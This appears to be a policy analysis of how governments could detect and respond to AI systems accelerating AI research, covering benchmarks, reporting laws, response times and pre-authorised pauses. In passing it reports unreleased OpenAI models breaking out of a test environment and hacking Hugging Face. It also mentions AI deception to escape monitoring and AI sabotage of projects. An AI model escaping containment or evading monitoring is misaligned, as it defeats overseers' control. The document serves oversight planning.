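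Much of the apparent break also depended on a single model. Anthropic estimated that its trend had steepened 1.86 times if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it came one model later, at Opus 4.6. Its next release, Opus 4.7, was back near the old trend. Outside estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch's scale, but they were converted from Anthropic's scores, so they do not settle whether the trend broke. Epoch's 90% prediction interval for a new record in mid-August ran from 161.2 to 169.9, so a model could beat the trend by more than four months of progress without being unusual.

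### Saturated tests and uneven scales

A test saturates when the best models solve nearly all of it, after which even large improvements barely change the score. Saturation can therefore hide an acceleration, because scores level off while real progress speeds up. In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues judged in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that METR's measure of task length was close to saturation, because it had few tasks left that leading models could not complete. Todd put Mythos at about 40 hours on that measure, whose longest task takes 30 hours. On a test of reproducing results, AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later, according to an Anthropic text that 53AI reposted. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that, across the field, tests meant to stay hard for years are saturating in months.

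When a test saturates, evaluators need a new one with a new baseline. They can save months by running older models on it to reconstruct the earlier trend. A composite index handles this better because its maintainers can add harder tests as the old ones saturate.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the deeper objection that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as the Celsius scale does, so a steeper line may come from the measure and not from the models. Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that the slope of Epoch's index depends little on which benchmarks go into it. This evidence answers the worry about selection better than the one about units, because every benchmark could stretch the scale in the same region. Evaluators can reduce the risk by requiring two indices built from different kinds of task to agree, but they then have to wait for the slower one.

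### Staff surveys and company statements

Anthropic argues in the reposted text that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. The quickest way to collect such evidence is to survey researchers. Anthropic used a survey in its February risk report to support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR replied that the survey provided little information about the level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but because of evidence that appeared after the report.

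METR's other objection was that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. This objection matters more for a warning threshold because a survey only about whether a model can replace a researcher would miss that stage.

Later surveys have the same weaknesses. Todd reports that one of 18 Anthropic researchers considered Mythos a drop-in replacement for an entry-level colleague. If the 18 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to 27%. In another poll, staff estimated on average that Mythos made them about four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the figure at 1.6 times. Todd converts that into overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Surveys are quick but poorly calibrated. Repeating the same questions would help if the bias stayed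 constant, but people's idea of a large gain changes as they get used to the tools.

Google DeepMind's statements are hard to interpret for a different reason. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, which fits Google's October finding of no significant acceleration. But *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

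Both statements can be true, because AI may be doing much of the work that keeps progress steady as new ideas get harder to find, or a speed-up may have begun too recently to show in October. With the illustrative inputs above, a 30% speed-up would go undetected for most of a year, so a company that reports no significant acceleration should also report the smallest acceleration it could have detected.

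### Which indicators move first

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Four concern only the oversight of research: whether monitoring catches planted sabotage, how models behave in misalignment tests, how often AI-generated work has defects, and how often AI systems try to subvert real projects. These matter for safety but do not measure pace. The table lists the other ten with the paper's feasibility ratings. The timing in the last column follows from what each metric records.

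| Metric | Feasibility | When it is likely to move |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | High | Before automation, because ability comes before use |
| Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Moderate | Before automation, but trials take long to run |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Moderate to high | Just before or during automation |
| How compute is divided, including the share for internal AI agents | Moderate to high | During automation |
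| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | During automation |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | During automation |
| Staff surveys | High | During automation, with unknown bias |
| Compute as a share of research spending | High | Slowly, and also when chip prices change |
| Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Late; headcount may rise first |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Moderate to high | After progress has sped up |

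Scores on research tasks change earliest, but they are hard to convert into a pace of AI progress. According to Chan, Padarath and colleagues, these scores can show that automation is getting closer but not how far away it is. In addition, most current tests cover software engineering but not choosing which ideas to pursue.

Company records are probably the best basis for a threshold. Developers already track their compute closely, so they could calculate every week what share internal AI agents use. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that someone must first build a system to classify the uses. Evaluators could also draw 1,000 research tasks at random from company logs and count how many AI completed alone. If the true share were 50%, the standard error would be 1.6 percentage points. A threshold on that share can be checked without estimating a trend, which removes the longest part of the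 evaluation delay.

Such records can miss an acceleration because a single remaining human task, such as setting the direction of research, can hold back the pace even when automation is already high. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that when AI takes over that task, progress could speed up dramatically while the records hardly change. Companies also collect most of these figures themselves and might understate automation to avoid regulation. A threshold based on records therefore has to be set well below full automation, and confirming a change in pace still requires an index of progress.

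### A published test for a break in the trend

Anterola and colleagues turn the thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic into a common minimum: AI makes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. Their procedure has three steps. Evaluators choose a measure of progress, preferably Epoch's index. They then fit a baseline slope, r₀, to a fixed period such as 2024. The period has to stay fixed because a baseline that kept absorbing new scores would rise along with a steady acceleration, and the break might never appear. Finally, they compare a company's latest frontier model with an earlier one released at least three months before:

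pace ratio = (new score − earlier score) / (years between the releases × r₀)

A ratio of 5 or more means the company has crossed the threshold.

As a worked example, Mythos scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, and Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 134 days earlier, scored 145. The gain is equivalent to 43.6 points a year. The baseline, from two older Claude models, is 16.4 points a year, so the ratio is 2.66 and Mythos does not cross the threshold. Measured from Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos, the ratio is 3.29. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the two-standard-error range around 2.66 runs from about 1.7 to 3.6, even if the baseline is exactly right. The data therefore rule out a pace five times the baseline but barely distinguish a doubling from a tripling.

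Outsiders can repeat the procedure from published scores, but it is slow. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that it is backward-looking, since it measures a gain made before the new model could help with research. They would also prefer to date models from internal availability, because a company could delay a release to avoid crossing the threshold. On the 17-month curve, the pace reaches 5 in month 15.2, but the three-month average does not reach 5 until month 16.5. By then the current pace is 7.6, and the tenfold pace is less than three weeks away. The test is therefore useful as a common definition of acceleration but poorly suited to giving early warning.

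### Giving the delay a range

The range for the evaluation delay depends on the indicator named in the threshold. If the indicator is a level of automation, evaluators add the longest likely gap between measurements to the time it takes to run and check a measurement. With weekly records and two weeks of checking, the total is less than a month. It is about four months if an outside review takes as long as METR's did.

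To estimate the delay at a given rate of progress, they first estimate s and k from past scores and set b from the threshold. They then calculate the months of data needed, round up to the next scheduled score and add the time for interpretation. The next table shows the results for a doubled pace, again with s = 2 and b = 1.25.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between scores | 1 month | 1 month | 2 months |
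| Method | Trends join at a known break | Fresh slope | Fresh slope |
| Chance of a signal by then | Over 50% | About 50% | Over 90% |
| Data needed | 3 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| Running and interpreting | 1 week | 1 month | 3 months |
| Evaluation delay | About 3 months | 6 months | 13 months |

Evaluators should then replay the procedure on old data, adding one score at a time, to see when it would have revealed the 2024 speed-up and how often it would have raised a false alarm. A two-standard-error test run once gives a false alarm about 2% of the time. Running it monthly for a year could raise the chance of at least one false alarm to nearly a quarter. A stricter test may therefore be necessary, but it would lengthen the delay.

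The delay also has to be estimated for the same acceleration curve as the window it is subtracted from, because a faster acceleration becomes detectable sooner. If r is 2.09, the pace doubles after 4.2 months and reaches tenfold after 7.6. Monthly scores reveal the change about three months after the doubling, which leaves only about two weeks before the tenfold pace. On the slower 17-month curve, detection takes 3.7 months but leaves almost four months.

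## Estimating the reporting delay

The reporting delay depends mostly on who decides how to respond. If the developer can order the response itself, for instance by tightening security or pausing a project, the finding only has to reach decision-makers inside the company, which should take days. If a government has to decide, the finding has to reach its officials, which may happen late or not at all.

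Suppose a developer's internal dashboard shows that AI systems complete half of all research tasks alone, which is the warning threshold. The team that runs the dashboard tells the head of safety. Lawyers work out whether any rule requires the company to report the figure, and managers decide how much detail to include. The report then goes to an agency, where someone has to read it, see why it matters and pass it to an official with the power to act. The lawyers' answer matters most, because the company may not report the figure if no rule requires it to.

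### What developers must report, to whom and by when

Three sets of rules apply to the largest developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice. The California deadlines below come from the statute as published by Counsel Stack, a legal database, and from Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The New York deadlines come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law-firm alert, gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2027. The European deadlines come from the code the Commission published in July 2025.

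| Rules | Serious incidents | Risks from internal use | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Within 15 days of discovery | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | Within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the office accepts | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
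| EU AI Act and code | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | General safety framework; detailed report when a model goes on the market | The European Commission's AI Office |

Both states shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger.

The European rules are the hardest to apply to a model that never leaves the company. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) argue that the EU AI Act covers most such models. The act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and a model built into such a system counts as placed on the market. The act exempts systems made solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think that speeding up commercial model development would not qualify. For internal models, however, they expect regulators to receive mainly the general framework, not the detailed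 report with test results. That report should also be due if an internal model counts as being on the market, but Kwon and Casper call key boundaries of the act untested, so a planner cannot count on regulators receiving it.

None of these recipients is an obvious choice to decide how to respond to runaway AI research, so they have to pass the report on. California's emergency office may send incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the statute does not list the internal-use summaries among the documents the office may send. New York's office may pass on both at its discretion. Both states require the office to review the incident reports that developers send, but neither statute requires it to review the summaries.

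### Whether crossing a threshold is reportable

The RAISE Act counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents: unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A doubling in the pace of research is none of these, so neither the Act's 72-hour reporting deadline nor California's 15-day deadline would apply to it.

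The summaries come closer because they concern internal use, but developers have to summarise only their assessments of catastrophic risk. Both states define this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. In New York, the incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control. A developer that thinks faster research makes loss of control more likely could include the pace of research in its assessment. But it could also report that the risk is low without mentioning that AI systems now do half the research.

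These definitions exclude even serious incidents. In July, OpenAI's unreleased models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, concludes that neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. If the laws don't cover a break-in by some 1,200 AI agents, they certainly don't require a company to report a rise in an internal metric.

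In Europe, a developer that has filed a detailed report must update it when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because the model has gained new tools. The developer judges what is material, and Kwon and Casper point out that a company can improve an internal model a little every day and treat each change as immaterial, even though the changes together transform the model. They find a similar gap in the two state laws, which require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company but don't define the word.

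These texts support Chan and colleagues' judgement that existing rules either don't cover internal research use or name no indicators. The state laws name no indicators, and the European rules have both faults to some degree.

A software intelligence explosion would widen another gap in New York's law, which covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Software progress gets more capability from the same computing power, so successive models could become far more capable while staying below that cutoff. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, uses the same cutoff and would let officials raise it but not lower it.

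One bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), does mention acceleration. Introduced in June, it would require developers to report evidence that a model "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders of the most serious cases. Nine days would be a very good reporting delay. But AI systems at these companies do research when researchers tell them to, so the word "unprompted", read literally, would exclude ordinary automation, however far it had gone.

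### How long a periodic report takes

Even if developers did put acceleration in their summaries, the finding would have to wait for the next one. Let P be the interval between reports and D the time for drafting and review. A crossing is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval, so it waits P/2 on average and P at worst:

average delay = P/2 + D

longest delay = P + D

The finding of 10 January comes too late for the fourth-quarter summary, which closed on 31 December, so it goes into the first-quarter summary, which closes on 31 March. If D is one month, that summary reaches the agency on 30 April, 110 days after the finding. Under a 72-hour reporting duty, the agency would have had the finding by 13 January.

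The table compares the duties on the 17-month acceleration curve, assuming evaluators finish measuring just as the pace reaches twice its starting level.

| Duty | Average delay | Longest delay | Pace after the longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 3 days or less | 3 days | 2.0 |
| 15 days | 15 days or less | 15 days | 2.1 |
| Quarterly report | 2.5 months | 4 months | 3.5 |
| Half-yearly report | 4 months | 7 months | 7.6 |

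With half-yearly reports, an official might not learn that research had doubled in speed until it was already running at more than seven times its old pace. Quarterly reports are less bad, but a finding still has a one-in-three chance of waiting more than two months before drafting starts. Half-yearly reporting could happen in California, where the developer can specify its own schedule as long as it is reasonable.

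Drafting time deserves as much attention as frequency. Cutting D from a month to a week shortens the average delay by about three weeks, as much as doubling the frequency of quarterly reports. A form with five numbers takes far less time to draft than a narrative about catastrophic risk.

The delay may be longer than 72 hours because the clock can start late. If a company spends two weeks debating whether an event is reportable, the delay is 17 days. New York's reference to reasonable belief limits this tactic, and both states allow developers to amend a report later, so a company doesn't need to be certain before it files.

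### Voluntary channels

No law in force requires anyone to report acceleration, so governments learn about it mainly from what developers choose to publish. In September 2026, Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and OpenAI released *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. The figures on research that AI systems did with only high-level supervision, 1% in March and 26% in August, come from Anthropic's paper.

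Those two figures allow a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose a government had set a threshold at 10% and learned from the September paper that the share had crossed it. If the share grew by the same factor each month, it passed 10% around the end of June, two to three months before publication. If it grew by the same number of points each month, it passed 10% in early May, four to five months before publication. Part of the delay may be evaluation delay, since Anthropic may not have calculated the figure at once. Even so, voluntary publication was about as slow as a quarterly report.

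Voluntary reporting is also less dependable. A developer can stop publishing, change a definition, or redact important information, as Anthropic did in its August risk report. Chan and colleagues describe voluntary reporting of key indicators as incomplete and uneven.

Outside evaluators can see more than the public, but they have not reported any faster. METR's *Frontier risk report* covering February and March 2026 came out in May, the same month as its review of Anthropic's February risk report. An evaluator could call an official as soon as it saw something alarming, but whether it saw the problem in time would depend on the developer's staff being willing to talk.

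Employees could also report directly to an official. Kwon and Casper point out that to do so they have to recognise the problem, understand why it matters to a regulator and accept a risk to their careers. A cautious employee will ask for permission before passing on a figure, which involves the company's lawyers and managers, and direct reporting was useful because it avoided them.

Legal protection for whistleblowers helps only partly. California protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. New York's act has no equivalent. The Institute for Progress thinks the California protections could extend to automated research if an employee reasonably believes that it creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. An employee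 who knows only that the pace has doubled would take some risk by relying on that interpretation.

### Proposals for faster reporting

The easiest improvement would be to name the indicators. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest four for confidential reporting to governments: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert projects, how companies divide their compute, and how much of their research spending goes on compute. They add that governments might receive the figures as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide the case that matters, where one company speeds up and the others do not. Chan and colleagues also want companies to report how they split research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for AI workers, which would help outsiders estimate r.

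Sources disagree somewhat about whether reporting should be mandatory. Chan and colleagues favour considering mandatory reports to governments and auditors. The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish most of this information voluntarily and would limit public-disclosure mandates to risk management. But its objection is to forced publication, and a short confidential report would avoid most of that problem.

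Naming an indicator makes it possible to attach a deadline to it. Kwon and Casper discuss reporting triggers based on what a model can do or what a company uses it for, instead of fixed dates. The drawbacks they list are extra administration, the difficulty of choosing and updating the levels, and companies training models to pass the tests. A mechanical trigger, such as the total compute a company uses to run a model internally, is easier to verify but may not track the danger well. For acceleration, a 72-hour reporting duty tied to a named level of automation looks like the best compromise. It would produce some false alarms, but a mistaken report to a confidential office does little harm as long as the report does not itself start the response.

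Penalties would have to be large enough to influence developers. New York can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation. The law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine would be less than 0.2% of their revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could be fined $1 million per day.

Resident auditors would shorten the delay most, because an independent observer would already be on site when the dashboard changed. Chan and colleagues cite two American models: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at power stations, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks. The Institute for Progress proposes placing staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Commerce Department, inside AI companies and giving the center a direct line to a senior White House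 or cabinet official. The direct line matters as much as the inspectors because it avoids the delay of passing reports from one agency to the next.

The think tank puts the center's minimum budget at $84 million a year for 184 staff, or about $460,000 each. At that rate, four residents at each of five companies would cost roughly $9 million a year. Money is therefore a much smaller obstacle than finding people who understand the research, keeping them independent of the companies and protecting the secrets they see.

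Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private verifiers would examine the largest developers and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not delay it. But verifiers would only have to report every six months, which is too slow for a warning. The first report could also take two years to arrive after the bill became law, even if licensing took no time. Officials would have 180 days to write the rules, developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, and the verifier would have up to six months to report.

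### Choosing a figure

A planner should estimate the delay for the route the finding will take. About a week is reasonable if the company itself decides. For a government with resident auditors or a 72-hour reporting duty, two to four weeks allows for internal argument and for the agency to reach the right official. For quarterly summaries that include the indicator, the estimate should be two and a half to four months, plus the time to pass them on. For a government that relies on the present laws, no figure is safe, because the report may never come. That government needs a new rule, or at least a firm agreement with the developer, before it can subtract a reporting delay.

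## Estimating deliberation and implementation time

Once officials have the report, they have to choose a response, and then someone has to carry it out. Planners should estimate the two steps separately because different preparations shorten them. Officials can deliberate faster when they already have the legal power to act and trust the measurement. Building and testing the tools in advance shortens implementation. For example, an official with full power to pause a company's research still has to wait if nobody can tell which jobs on the company's chips are research.

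Deliberation and implementation can overlap. If a company spends the last three weeks of deliberation preparing for a pause, the planner counts those weeks only once.

### How long past responses took

No government has yet had to stop an acceleration in AI research, so the evidence has to come from other emergencies and from slower decisions about AI.

| Case | Warning | Decision | Effect | Warning to decision | Decision to effect |
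|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding of US flights | First crash, 8:46 a.m., 11 September 2001 | Landing order, shortly after 9:42 a.m. | Airspace clear, 12:16 p.m. | 1 hour | 2.5 hours |
| US bank rescue | Lehman Brothers fails, 15 September 2008 | Law signed, 3 October | First large payments, 28 October | 18 days | 25 days |
| Hugging Face incident, US response | July 2026 | Subpoenas, confirmed in mid-October | None yet | Under 4 months | Unknown |
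| Hugging Face incident, EU response | July 2026 | Formal investigations, December at the earliest | None yet | Over 4 months | Unknown |
| Weaknesses in internet cryptography | Date not public | Faster switch announced, 5 December 2026 | First half of 2027 | Unknown | Up to 7 months |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Final approval, May 2024 | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 | 37 months | 26 months |

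Flights were grounded very quickly. The trade publication AIN (2007) reported that the New York control centre stopped departures in its own region at 9:06, three minutes after the second plane hit the World Trade Center. The national command centre then asked the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) whether to stop departures nationwide. According to the 9/11 Commission (2004), the command centre ordered the stop at 9:25, while FAA executives were still discussing it. After the Pentagon was hit, the command centre's operations manager, Ben Sliney, told every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport, an order nobody had given before. About 4,500 aircraft landed, and according to the National Archives' *Shutting Down the Sky* (2021), the airspace was clear at 12:16.

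Sliney had no plan to follow. He could move quickly because he understood the danger and was in a position to give the order, and because controllers land planes all day and were already talking to the pilots. A mistaken order would also have been fairly safe, since a needless landing costs money and strands passengers but rarely hurts anyone.

The bank rescue looks almost as fast, by the standards of a legislature. Swagel (2009), who was a Treasury official at the time, recounts that a run on money market funds after Lehman failed led the Treasury to ask Congress for $700 billion to buy assets that banks could not sell. The House rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September 2008. McEowen, in *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008*, records that the Senate passed its own version two days later and the president signed the law on 3 October.

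But the 18 days are counted from a disaster. Swagel and a colleague had already written an emergency plan for the banks, and Bank Director's *Break the Glass* says they showed it to the chairman of the Federal Reserve in April. The decision took almost six months from then, because the Treasury had neither the money nor the legal authority to carry out the plan. The six months are the better guide because a warning threshold is supposed to be crossed before anything has collapsed.

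In the AI cases, governments spent months collecting information. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October, as part of a consumer-protection probe it had begun that summer. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August. It asked for more information after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed whether the AI Act applied. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Neither a subpoena nor an investigation makes a company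 change how it works, so the time to a binding decision will be longer than the table suggests.

The cryptography case shows how long implementation can take after a quick decision. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies said they had told the US government first and were bringing forward their own switch to newer standards. They had strong reasons to hurry, and the replacement standards already existed, but the switch will still run into 2027.

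The AI Act gives an upper estimate of deliberation and implementation time for a government that needs a new law. Its implementation period was 26 months partly because legislators wanted to give companies time to comply. Deliberation was also slower than it would be in an emergency, though legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to the original proposal.

### Why officials hesitate after a warning

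Political scientists who study surprise attacks have found that political leaders often fail to respond to good warnings. Betts (1982), in *Surprise Attack*, argues that such attacks succeed because leaders do not believe the warnings, rather than because intelligence services fail to give them. In 1941 Stalin had plenty of evidence that Germany was about to invade, but he thought he could avert the attack by avoiding defensive measures that might provoke Germany. Betts finds similar missed opportunities before Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts.

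Leaders could reason similarly about AI. A president who believes that slowing domestic research would give China the lead has a strong reason to doubt a report that research has become dangerous. A more precise measurement would not remove that reason. *Analysis, War, and Decision*, an earlier article by Betts, argues that reorganising how analysts work and communicate cannot prevent strategic intelligence failures, because the evidence stays ambiguous and reforms fade over time.

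One fair objection is that scholars who call past warnings adequate are prone to hindsight bias, as an article in War on the Rocks about the 7 October 2023 attack on Israel points out. They study the warnings that came before attacks but seldom count the similar ones that came to nothing, so they have no benchmark for comparison. A leader who ignored a warning may have already seen several like it come to nothing. Setting a threshold in advance removes some of this bias, but the first government to see one crossed will have no record of false alarms to judge it by.

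Unclear authority can cause delay even when everyone believes the warning. At about 9:36 on 11 September, air traffic controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighter jets to intercept United 93, which hijackers had seized. The command centre replied that the decision had to come from people well above it. It had just grounded every civilian aircraft in the country on its own initiative when, at 9:49, it told FAA headquarters that someone would have to decide about the fighters within about ten minutes. The plane crashed at 10:03, and the 9/11 Commission found that headquarters never asked the military for help.

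Officials also respond slowly to alarms they do not trust. Shapiro and Cohen studied the Homeland Security Advisory System, the colour-coded terrorism alerts the US government introduced after 2001. They argue that an alert can persuade people either by giving specific information about the threat or by coming from a system they already trust. The colour codes did neither, and people came to mistrust them deeply. A bare message that AI research has crossed a threshold would have the same weakness, so the message should include the underlying data, and officials should have seen the indicator many times before it matters.

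Some deliberation is worth the delay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the past century running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks". Technology can speed up tenfold without the people deciding about it thinking any faster. Chan and colleagues suggest using AI systems in policy work to help governments keep up. This could shorten drafting and analysis, but it would do less to shorten votes, court hearings and the time leaders need to trust one another.

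The formula for the pace of progress can be used to calculate how much progress AI makes while officials deliberate. As the pace rises from m₁ to m₂, AI makes T × ln(m₂/m₁) months of progress, measured at today's rate. Suppose that, on the 17-month curve, officials receive a report when the pace has just doubled. If they deliberate for five months, the pace rises from 2 to 4.2 times today's rate and AI makes about 14 months of progress, compared with one month of progress if they deliberate for two weeks.

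### What a response would involve

Most proposals amount to one of four measures: pausing certain research workloads, limiting a company's internal use of AI, moving its computing power to other work, or reaching an international agreement. The times in the table are rough estimates based on the steps each measure requires.

| Measure | With preparation | Without preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Pause named research workloads | Hours to 1 week | 1 to 3 months |
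| Limit internal use of AI in research | 2 to 4 weeks | 2 to 6 months |
| Move chips and staff to other work | 1 to 3 months | 3 to 12 months |
| International agreement with verification | 3 to 12 months | 3 to 5 years |

A pause is the quickest response. Engineers can stop a computing job in minutes, and a training run can later continue from its last saved copy. Deciding which jobs to stop is harder, since the same cluster may be serving customers, testing safeguards and training the next model. If the company already labels its jobs, a pause takes hours, plus a few days for inspectors to check that nothing has restarted elsewhere. If it doesn't, someone has to classify the jobs first, and the company has an incentive to label research as something else. Chan and colleagues propose working out the procedure beforehand with data centre operators as well as AI companies, which would give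 the government a second party able to stop the work.

Limiting internal use takes longer because people have to take over the work the AI systems were doing. A company whose models write most of its code can't return to its old methods quickly, and its staff may be out of practice. Chan and colleagues also suggest moving some research systems onto networks with no outside connection. A company without such a network would need months to build one.

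Another option is to limit how much capabilities may rise within a given period. This is attractive because it targets the acceleration itself, but enforcing it would mean waiting months for each measurement of progress. A government could enforce a cap on internal AI agents' share of compute much sooner.

The Institute for Progress prefers reallocation, which it calls "pacing". Once a dangerous activity passes its threshold, the government would encourage the company to move chips and researchers into safety work, products or defences against misuse. The company keeps earning money, so it has less reason to resist. Moving the chips is easier than finding new projects for researchers and new budgets for managers. The think tank also wants the plan to cover how the companies stay commercially viable.

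A single country could apply these three measures without new technology. The Institute for Progress thinks domestic enforcement may already be feasible through the threat of legal action, but it would not stop rivals abroad. The think tank estimates that Chinese models trail the frontier by about eight months, so a pause in the United States alone might keep others from getting the most advanced capabilities for roughly that long, or less if someone stole the model.

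An international agreement would avoid that problem, but each side would need to know that the other was complying. The Institute for Progress describes several ways to check:

- meters in a data centre that infer the type of work from signals such as power draw
- secure mechanisms inside chips that confirm claims about how their owner uses them
- random checks that repeat a small part of a computation and compare the results
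- a trusted AI inspector that reads confidential records, reports only whether there was a breach, and then has its memory wiped

None of these tools is mature, and by some optimistic estimates barely 50 people in the world work on them. Their developers would first need hardware to experiment on, which could cost tens of millions of dollars, then teams to try to defeat the tools, and finally a working data centre that combines the parts. Governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut data centres down.

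Nuclear arms control gives some idea of the timescale. The Institute for Progress holds up Project Vela as a model. The Pentagon's research agency started the project in 1959 to detect nuclear tests, and its first satellites went into orbit in October 1963, a week after the Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect. Diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958, but the final round of talks, the signing and the ratification together took less than three months. The treaty left out underground tests, largely because the two sides could not agree on how to verify a ban on them.

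AI could help engineers develop verification tools faster than the four years of Project Vela. But even if it halved that time, the tools would take two years, while a domestic pause gains about eight months. No realistic warning threshold can come early enough to trigger this work, so governments have to begin it before any threshold is crossed. Until the tools exist, planners should set thresholds by counting back from a domestic response.

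### Emergency plans and exercises

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith et al., 2024) examines how the US government would cope with several AI emergencies, one of which begins with automated research. In that scenario, one generation of AI systems makes a company's research two to three times as fast, and early estimates suggest the next will make it ten times as fast. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in the government to contact. National security officials have heard of an intelligence explosion and do not dismiss it, but they give it a lower priority than threats from China. The company goes ahead because it fears that a less careful competitor will.

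Much of the delay in this scenario comes before anyone considers a response. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend a hotline with trained staff, an emergency unit that can alert national security advisers, and a clear division of responsibility between agencies. They also want formal plans with "red lines" or triggers that specify when to activate them. When they wrote, the government's National Preparedness Report did not include AI risks. Their scenario analysis does not estimate how many days any of these steps would take, so it is more useful for finding delays than for measuring them.

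Exercises have a similar limitation. Chan and colleagues recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion and cite existing ones from Intelligence Rising, the AI Futures Project and RAND. A game that compresses months into an afternoon can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to act, but it can't show how long they would take to settle which of them should.

A government could measure its deliberation time with a real-time drill. Officials receive, without notice, a realistic report that AI systems now do half the research at a leading company. The organisers record how long it takes until someone with the necessary authority signs or refuses to sign an order for a pause. A second drill at the company can time the pause itself on a small part of its computing cluster. Planners should treat the results as minimums, because officials in a drill know that nobody will lose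 billions of dollars and no company will take them to court.

Drills also reveal mistakes in the plans. On 11 September, Air Force fighters at Langley in Virginia were in the air about six minutes after the order to launch. But the order gave no location or distance for the target, and a standard flight plan for quick departures sent the fighters east over the ocean. They were about 150 miles away when the third plane hit the Pentagon.

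### Pre-authorised responses

A pre-authorised response is a measure that leaders approve in advance and that starts without a new decision when the threshold is crossed. For example, a law could require any company whose AI systems complete half of its research tasks alone to stop expanding automated research for 30 days. Officials would still confirm that the measurement was genuine, which might take a day. They would then decide what to do next during the 30 days, so most of the deliberation would happen after the response had started.

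If a government would otherwise deliberate for five months, the measure saves nearly all of that time. It saves no implementation time unless the company has also labelled its jobs and tested the pause.

Many proposals stop short of deciding the response in advance. Under the Institute for Progress's plan, crossing a threshold leads officials to consider moving resources. The think tank does not want the government or companies to commit to particular guidelines yet, and it values the planning more than the exact rules. Planning ahead saves the weeks that officials would spend drafting options, but they still have to make the decision, and according to Betts that is where warnings fail.

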